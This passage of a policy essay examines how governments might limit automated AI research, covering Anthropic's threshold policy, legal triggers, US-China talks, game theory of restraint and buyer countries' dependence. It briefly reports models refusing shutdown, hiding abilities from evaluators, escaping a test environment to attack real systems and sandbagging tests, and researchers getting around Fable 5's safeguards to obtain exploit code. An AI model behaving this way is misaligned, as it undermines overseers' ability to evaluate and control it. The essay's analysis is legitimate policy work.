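### What followed from meeting it

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Semafor reported that until February 2026 the company's policy was to stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge partly because, one executive said, unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

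At this threshold, Anthropic plans to start ambitious security research and to keep logs of all critical AI development, which it will search with AI for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic checks of how Claude tends to behave, and wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses. It will publish its progress and findings, subject to review by at least one independent expert organisation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version by the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets and "not hard commitments".

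Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a leading state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training. Anthropic thinks the best way to put this into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers should have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. A law could assign those decisions to a regulator.

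In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its speed and on new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also postponed training its next model that month, though its plan for the threshold did not require it to.

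A company can also rewrite its own threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to be stricter than their rules when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. A company could not rewrite a threshold set by law, but a legislature might take years to correct a bad one.

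### Scores on research tests

A government with access to a model can test it without seeing the company's research records. But models can become too capable for the tests to measure precisely. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so it does not give precise estimates above 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

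A legal threshold of 100 hours would have been useless at that point, because METR had no reliable way to tell whether a model had reached it. A threshold of 8 hours would have been measurable, but it would have covered Mythos Preview even at a company that never used it for AI research. Anthropic had a similar problem by August. Its best task-based tests no longer registered improvements, and it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

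Developers could game this trigger by keeping their best model away from the testers, or by submitting it with weaker tools than their own researchers use. A model might also recognise the test and do worse on purpose. Even without such manipulation, the score may not reflect how far AI has automated real research, as Chan and colleagues warn.

### Compute

Outsiders can check compute more easily than any other trigger. Chip sellers know what a developer bought, and cloud providers have records of what it rented. California, New York and the sponsors of the federal ban use training compute to decide which models their rules cover.

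However, a limit on training compute would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, a trigger based on research compute might have worked better. But research compute is harder to check, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers, and only the developer knows which they are doing.

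A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below a threshold of 10^26. Automated research might make this happen sooner. Lowering the threshold each year would solve the problem, but the law would then cover more models that are harmless. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on the outputs of a large one, unless the law counted the compute used for both.

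### What people understand

For the other triggers, a regulator can mostly use data that companies already have. But finding out whether people understand the research requires questioning them, as in a comprehension audit. Lin and colleagues, whose work Bodkin and colleagues build on, argue that human oversight becomes empty below a minimum level of understanding. They propose checking for that level by periodically questioning people without letting them use AI to answer, but do not specify how this would work at a frontier developer.

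Regulators already certify what people know in some dangerous jobs, including running nuclear reactors. Engineers understand the principles of reactors well, but nobody understands large neural networks that well, so an examination could cover only the research itself.

A company might game the test by coaching a few articulate employees and making them responsible for work that others had approved. Choosing the work in secret and questioning the people who approved it would make this harder. The trigger could come too early, since people misunderstood plenty of harmless research even before AI did any of it. It could also come too late to slow anything down, because a team that can explain every change may still be progressing dangerously fast.

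### Three teams, six triggers

Suppose three companies each have one research team, and all three use the same frontier model. Its developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it passes a hard test of research ability.

At the first company, ten researchers use the model as a coding assistant. They choose every experiment, direct each step and read the results. At the second, the model runs 500 agents that propose 200 changes to the training method a day. The same engineer has to approve each one, which leaves 2.4 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. The third company runs a closed loop, in which agents choose the goals, run the experiments and put the results into the next model without asking anyone.

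| Trigger | Coding assistants | Agents with one approver | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of the work | No | Yes | Yes |
| No person approves the results | No | No | Yes |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| The model passes the research test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training took more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody responsible can explain the work | No | Probably | Yes |

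All three companies use the same model, so the test and the compute threshold cannot distinguish between them. If that model were small enough to fall below both limits, neither would apply, even to the closed loop.

Research speed also does not distinguish the company with coding assistants from a closed loop. At Anthropic, AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people, so the company could double its research speed, while a closed loop that kept producing bad ideas would not.

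The company with one approver is the hardest to deal with. A rule against unapproved research would miss it, although nobody can properly study a change to a training method in 2.4 minutes. A limit based on AI's share of the work would cover it, but would also cover a careful company where AI led most tasks and people took the time to understand the results. A law could apply only when AI leads most of the work and nobody responsible can explain that work. This would cover the company with one approver and the closed loop, but not the coding assistants. However, it would depend on the company's own ratings of its work and on untried audits.

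A legislature can accept more error in a legal limit when the consequences of crossing it are mild. If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, and the only result is a duty to send a regulator some figures, the mistake does little harm. An order to stop research could delay a company by months, and a conviction under the Sanders and Casar bill could put someone in prison for years. Compute and test scores are therefore reasonable ways to decide who has to report and admit inspectors. Before ordering research to stop, a regulator should also have evidence of how the company uses the model and whether anyone there understands what it is doing.

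## Whether one state can hold back while others continue

A legal limit binds only the companies subject to it. If the United States made its frontier developers wait, Chinese developers could continue. Opponents of limits conclude that a country that restrains itself will lose the lead to its rival. Many supporters of limits accept part of this argument, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks for international work for that reason.

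### What a delay would cost the country that waits

Axios described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing commercially, strategically and technologically. American companies and policymakers worry most about China, whose developers often publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so no government can recall one once it has been released.

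President Trump gave the simplest version of the argument after meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. He said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year, "maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is nine months, in line with Amodei's estimate, and Chinese progress continues at its usual pace, a three-month halt by every American developer would use up a third of it. If the lead is at least a year, as Trump's figures imply, the same halt would use up at most a quarter. Trump's claim of a larger lead therefore weakens his reason for refusing to slow down.

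The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers catch up partly by distilling existing models, and they can't distil one that hasn't been built. But the loss would be greater if automation kept speeding up research. If the pace doubled, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before, so each month of waiting would give up twice as much progress.

Anthropic accepts much of the race argument. It warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. One laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which developer leads.

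### When restraint is stable

In November 2026 Conitzer used game theory to test whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two parties, either companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. The process does expected damage of *r*, which both parties suffer equally, whoever started it.

If both states start a process, the damage depends on how the dangers combine. In one version of the game, two processes do twice the damage of one. In the other, the second process adds no damage, because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

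| | Damage adds up | Damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* |
| Only A starts | 1 − *r*, −*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| Only B starts | −*r*, 1 − *r* | −*r*, 1 − *r* |
| Neither starts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is 1/4, both start, and both end up better off than if neither had. If *r* is 3/4, each still gains 1/4 by starting, so both start and end up at −1/2, when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. An agreement would help both parties, but each would gain by breaking it. If *r* is 3/2, a party that starts loses more than it gains, so neither has a reason to start, even without an agreement.

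If the second party to start adds no further damage, the parties no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is below 1, both start and both benefit. When *r* is above 1, two outcomes are stable, one where both hold back and one where both start. Neither party wants to start first, but once one has, the other gains by joining in because the danger is already there. For example, if *r* is 3/2, each party gets −1/2 when both start, while a party that holds back alone gets −3/2.

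Conitzer compares this second case to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights them anyway, the other will not save the house by going without. Conitzer thinks habit could lead people into this position. The tenants have always burned tiny candles without harm, but one day the shops sell only very large ones. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems, and may expect everyone to do the same with stronger ones.

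The truth is probably between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the prisoner's dilemma applies when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and the flammable house applies when *r* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each party does best to hold back even if its rival does not.

In the flammable house, a country's choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. Suppose the damage is the same whether one country continues or both do. With *r* at 3/2, a country should hold back if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its rival is secretly continuing. With *r* at 3, it should hold back if it thinks that chance is less than two in three. So the greater the danger, the less sure a country needs to be that its rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information would not be enough, because each side would also need to face a penalty for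 cheating.

Both parties in the game agree on *r*, but real governments may not. A government that puts *r* at 1/4 will start regardless. If the damage is not cumulative, a government that puts *r* at 3/2 will then follow, even though it thinks the result will be terrible. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Conitzer thinks most people at the FAR.AI event would put *r* well above 3/2.

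The game also has no special reward for being ahead, although the race argument is about that reward. If a party that starts alone gets an extra prize of 1/2, mutual restraint is stable only when *r* is above 3/2, rather than 1.

### What a lead is worth

Each side has reasons to fear the other's lead. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Amodei has argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security, even while calling for a slowdown. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. A developer that is well ahead also has time for safety work, since it can stop to fix a problem without losing its place.

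Supporters of restraint reply that a lead in AI helps a country only if someone there controls the systems. An AI system that ignores its makers' instructions does not strengthen their country's army, and it could attack that country's power grid as easily as a rival's.

An invented example shows the tradeoff between being first and keeping control. A country has a 70% chance of reaching self-improving AI first if it races, and a 40% chance if it waits to do more safety work. Waiting raises its chance of keeping control of what it builds from 50% to 90%. Its rival races in either case and has a 50% chance of keeping control.

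| Outcome | If the country races | If it waits |
|---|---|---|
| It leads and has control | 35% | 36% |
| Its rival leads and has control | 15% | 30% |
| Whoever leads has lost control | 50% | 34% |

Waiting leaves the country's chance of a useful lead almost unchanged, but it makes loss of control much less likely and a successful rival twice as likely. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice unless the country would rather lose control of AI than see its rival succeed. But if safety work had no effect, so that the country had a 50% chance of control whether or not it waited, waiting would only help the rival.

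So the dispute is largely about how much a delay would improve safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It found no reliable evidence that they would work well enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a good reason to doubt that the winner of a race would control what it had built, but weaker evidence that a few months' delay would solve the problem. Amodei expects a larger benefit, but from an extra year or two.

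### Why research is harder to see than a missile silo

A country that holds back will want to know whether its rival is holding back too. A very large training run is harder to find than a missile silo, which stays in one place, has one purpose and is visible from a satellite. But the run still leaves traces, because it keeps tens of thousands of linked chips busy for weeks or months in buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling.

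Research on existing chips leaves much weaker traces. It consists largely of short experiments, which a developer can spread across several sites. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses most of them to answer customers' questions, and moves 5,000 to forbidden experiments. The buildings would look the same, and the electricity bill might hardly change. The experiments might produce a better training method that fits in a few pages of code, which the company could store anywhere and use once a pause ended.

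Anthropic similarly considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It adds that the equipment has many ordinary uses and that a company that quietly continued while others stopped could take the lead. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an analyst, Enderle, who thinks scattered computing resources and research on algorithms are far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Enderle also sees Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism more as marketing than as a concrete plan.

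### What chips, inspectors and staff could reveal

Checks built into chips could provide the most continuous evidence. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of its approximate location, how heavily it has been used and how many other chips it was connected to. The record would help expose a large training run at an undeclared site, but it would be less useful for detecting automated research, because a model performs much the same calculations whether it is writing code for a customer or for its own developer.

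Telling the two apart would require knowing what each job computes. A chip could store a digital fingerprint of each job's code and data, and inspectors could later rerun a small sample of jobs to check that the company had described them truthfully. Older chips would need new equipment. Smuggled chips would be missing from any register, which could be a serious gap in China, where they may make up a large share of the total.

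Inspectors could examine what a chip cannot record, such as research plans, agents' permissions, and whether the experiments match the stated purpose. As in a comprehension audit, a random sample of jobs would probably include a forbidden one if these were common, but the inspectors would have to recognise it. METR found the evidence at Anthropic hard to interpret even though Anthropic had invited it in. Inspectors from a rival country would get less help and might take home the training methods they saw. A neutral agency could reduce that danger if both sides trusted it.

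Staff could reveal what a project is for, or that a site exists. Even a well-run inspection can miss an undeclared laboratory, but the people who work there know about it. They would also take the greatest risk, because a government might treat employees as spies if they reported a secret national project to foreigners. Automation makes staff a weaker source of information, because a project that once needed 500 researchers, any of whom might talk, might need only 20 if AI agents did most of the work.

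A government that wanted to cheat on a large scale would therefore have to hide chips from their suppliers, experiments from inspectors, and the whole project from any of its own employees who might object on moral grounds. It might manage this for a while. But in Conitzer's analogy of the flammable house, a country needs only enough confidence that its rival is holding back to make its own restraint worthwhile, rather than proof.

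### Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause

In June, Anthropic described what a meaningful pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. If the means of verification existed, Anthropic expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause as long as the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

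Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile plants. Anthropic adds that such verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long".

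The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. The objection is strong when applied to limits on research. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked by counting and destroying physical objects, and neither side had to stop researching missiles. A limit on very large data centres would resemble it more closely than a limit on automated research would. The treaty also shows that verification cannot keep an unwilling party in an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

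### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

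At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks for November. China's foreign ministry listed both among eight points of consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Bessent gave more detail in a November speech, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

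Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips only days before, and that Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

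These steps could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Sharing test methods could also bring the two governments closer to the common view of the danger that Conitzer's game assumes. But a joint limit on research would require each country to let outsiders look inside its laboratories, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

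### China's rules on self-improving AI

Chinese authorities have addressed recursive self-improvement directly. On 14 September, TC260, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this trend could go beyond what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent any loss of human control over AI, with the help of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

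The committee also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. Much the same incidents worry American supporters of limits.

But the framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow. In an interview from the state broadcaster, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. The committee also names promoting AI innovation as its first priority, and its principles do not ban automated research.

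China has stricter rules for AI agents. According to Outlook India, a policy that three government bodies issued in May requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents. These rules could apply to agents that do AI research, but they concern how an agent behaves, and a well-behaved agent may still speed up the development of its successor.

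China's diplomats have responded cautiously to American calls for a slowdown. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper sound governance, according to Xinhua. The next day Guo urged countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said the United Nations should play the main role, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

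The shared concern gives negotiators a starting point, but two obstacles remain. Amodei has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not, and relies on state standards, security assessments and outside testing. China also regards American chip controls as part of the problem, and the standards committee lists among AI's safety risks the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software. Those controls are the main way the United States can slow its own companies while losing less of their lead, so they make it easier for one country to hold back alone but harder for the two to reach an agreement.

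### A proposed treaty and the Manchester Compact

Representative Ro Khanna wants the United States and China to ban recursive self-improvement together. On 27 September, just after the Washington summit, he called for an enforceable and verifiable treaty, with monitoring of frontier laboratories, IANS reported. American and Chinese technologists would first work out common safeguards. Khanna thinks China has its own reasons to agree, since AI that escaped control would be an even greater risk to "a much more closed society".

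Khanna said that the treaty would target AI that trains itself without people, and that no such system exists yet. The treaty would therefore be easier to accept, because neither country would have to give up anything its companies now sell. But like the Beijing red line, it would let developers automate nearly all of their research as long as people kept some part in it, so most of the race would continue unrestricted. The proposal has little chance under the present administration because Trump opposes international regulation.

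Britain is attempting something less demanding with more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, citing AISI's view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would rest on four guardrails:

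- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four limits automated research. But the second and third would produce some of the information needed for a later limit, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The G20 also includes both builder countries, neither of which joined other leaders' September call for control of frontier AI.

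The United States could still block or weaken the compact, since Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027 but has said the world cannot wait until then to act.

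## What changes for countries that buy their AI

An agreement between the United States and China would restrain companies in those two countries, but countries that buy their AI have no such companies to restrain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a place that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate how models are created. Its market may still give it some influence over how companies deploy their models and what they must prove about them. Automating AI research could reduce that influence and make buyers more dependent on foreign suppliers, but it could also make capable AI much cheaper for them.

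### When chips do the work of researchers

A country with few chips can still train good researchers. Britain's universities and companies trained them well enough to produce DeepMind, but Google bought it for about $500 million in 2014 and many British AI specialists later moved to the United States, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Automation threatens to make this strength less valuable because AI running on chips can increasingly do work that used to require people.

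*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the change by treating AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can do the rest, running on a fixed stock of chips. Better technology lets each chip do more research work and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

A simplified example shows why the second effect matters for a country that relies on talent. Suppose a country's research capacity is researchers^s × chips^(1−s), where s is the share of tasks that only people can do. Country A has four times as many researchers as country B, and B has four times as many chips as A. When s is 80%, A has about 2.3 times B's capacity. At 50%, they are equal. At 20%, B has about 2.3 times A's capacity, even though A has the same number of researchers as before. If every chip in both countries does twice as much work, both produce more research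 but the ratio stays the same.

Talent could keep its value if the tasks left to humans limited the pace of the rest of the work. A person with an unusually good sense of which experiments to run might then be worth more than ever. But frontier developers would need fewer such people, and could offer them very high pay and far more chips than a university in a buyer country could, so the country that educated them might gain little.

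Chips are also necessary for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. In one model, the two are strong substitutes. In another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour is of little use without more compute. Both results are discouraging for a country with few chips. If labour can replace compute, a country with many chips can run huge numbers of automated researchers, and if it can't, a shortage of chips holds back even excellent researchers, as it did before automation.

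Japan's Noetra project brings together robotics companies, manufacturers and a national research institute to develop AI for machines such as factory robots. Japan has the engineers and the factory data, but Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to decisions by the US government, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The advantage of having chips can also grow over time. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, those models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Automated research adds a shorter cycle, because a better model can help build its successor before earning any revenue.

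### Why buyers may get older models

A chip cannot answer a customer's question and run a research agent at the same time. As agents become more useful, a developer may earn more in the long run by using a new model for research than by selling access to it. Selling access also lets competitors distil the model or use it in their own research.

Developers already have to ration chips. Anthropic tightened limits on paying users at busy times in March 2026, and by May it had agreed to spend $1.25 billion a month on computing capacity from its competitor xAI, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

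There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a finished model off the market mainly to use it for research. The restrictions so far have had more to do with security, but the effect on buyers is the same: they get the best version late or not at all. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with more restrictions. Earlier in the year, the European Union got access to a Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations did.

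The same delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a buyer is always six months behind the best model in a builder country. If capability, which could mean the length of task that a model can complete, doubles every seven months, the best model is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, times as capable as the buyer's. If it doubles every four months, the best model is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

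| Buyer's delay | Gap if capability doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 9 months | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

To keep the gap at 1.8-fold after the speed-up, the buyer would have to cut its delay from six months to less than three and a half. If developers instead kept new models to themselves for longer, the longer delay and the faster pace would both widen the gap.

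The buyer's AI would still improve faster than before. In a year, it would become 8 times as capable if its capability doubled every four months, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubled every seven. A tax office that uses AI to answer letters would be better off, and might never notice the gap. The gap matters more when the buyer faces attackers or competitors who also use AI. If attackers have a newer model, a hospital's defences can become less adequate even as they improve. An exporter could lose customers to a foreign company that designs products with better AI.

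### Foreign risks and domestic powers

Buyers have always had to trust foreign companies to understand their own products. That becomes harder when a company's engineers have approved research they cannot explain. The engineer in the earlier example did not know that a new training method had dropped the tasks in which a model should stop and ask for permission. If a hospital abroad used agents based on that model, they might begin changing patients' appointments without asking.

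The hospital's government could test the agents and might discover the fault. It could also ban them from hospitals. But it could not question the engineer, inspect the training records or order the developer to stop using the method. If it asked the company for an explanation, the company might not have one. A ban would also do nothing about the next model, which the developer might already be training in the same way.

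Outside testers can help, but only if developers give them access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development and had changed its safeguards because of their findings. A year later it left Britain's AISI out of the tests before Mythos 5.1's release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. eWeek points out that AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the news "just the start of what is to come" and said a British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious".

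Universities in buyer countries may not be able to fill the gap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without enough compute can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a frontier system.

A country faces some risks from AI whether or not it buys any. OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could just as easily attack a bank in Kenya, even if Kenya had banned every foreign model. Kenya could punish misuse at home and require banks to protect themselves, but it could not regulate the training run that produced the agent.

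Faster development would also leave buyers less time to respond. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Buyer countries are especially likely to make that mistake because they may not learn what a model can do until it is released.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

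Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching both models off for everyone. That was the only sure way to comply, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models remained available.

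The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without depriving attackers of much.

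The cut-off affected allies as well as rivals. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that European governments, companies and research institutions in Project Glasswing lost access without notice, as did NATO. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access to Mythos and did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also lists foreign employees of US companies among the people banned, so the ban applied to foreign nationals even if they worked in the United States.

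Governments had to negotiate with Washington instead of the company. The EU held talks with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access at that week's G7 summit. French President Emmanuel Macron said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The European Commission said such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews (2026) reported.

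On 26 June the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for 19 days. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked with the government to extend access.

Fable 5 also came back with a new filter. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Customers abroad had no say in that trade-off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes this as a continuing form of control, in which the supplier can still decide after a sale who is eligible, how the product works, what it may do and when it changes. That control is strongest when an American company runs the model on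 its own systems.

After the controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the US Commerce Department can still withdraw access. The government can also restrict access without an export order. According to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), pressure from the administration was enough to make OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the June order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

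Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, argued at the time that losing access probably did Europe little short-term harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale and could do much the same work, and European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. Shamir also predicted that access would return, partly because Anthropic needed its foreign staff. The greater harm was to confidence, since every government had now seen that access could end within hours.

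Automating AI research would make a similar order more harmful in future. A country that uses Claude to write letters can switch to another model. But if a company there relies on Claude agents to build its own AI, the order would take away the agents that do most of its research. The better those agents became, the fewer people the company would have kept who could continue the work without them.

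### The November rule on rented chips

The second cut-off concerned chips. US rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but renting time on them elsewhere appeared to be legal. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly to meet this demand, and those countries became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge, now says such renting has been illegal since 2023. This surprised much of the industry.

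The bureau's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips need a US licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A frontier training run uses far more chips than that. The rule applies worldwide to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries.

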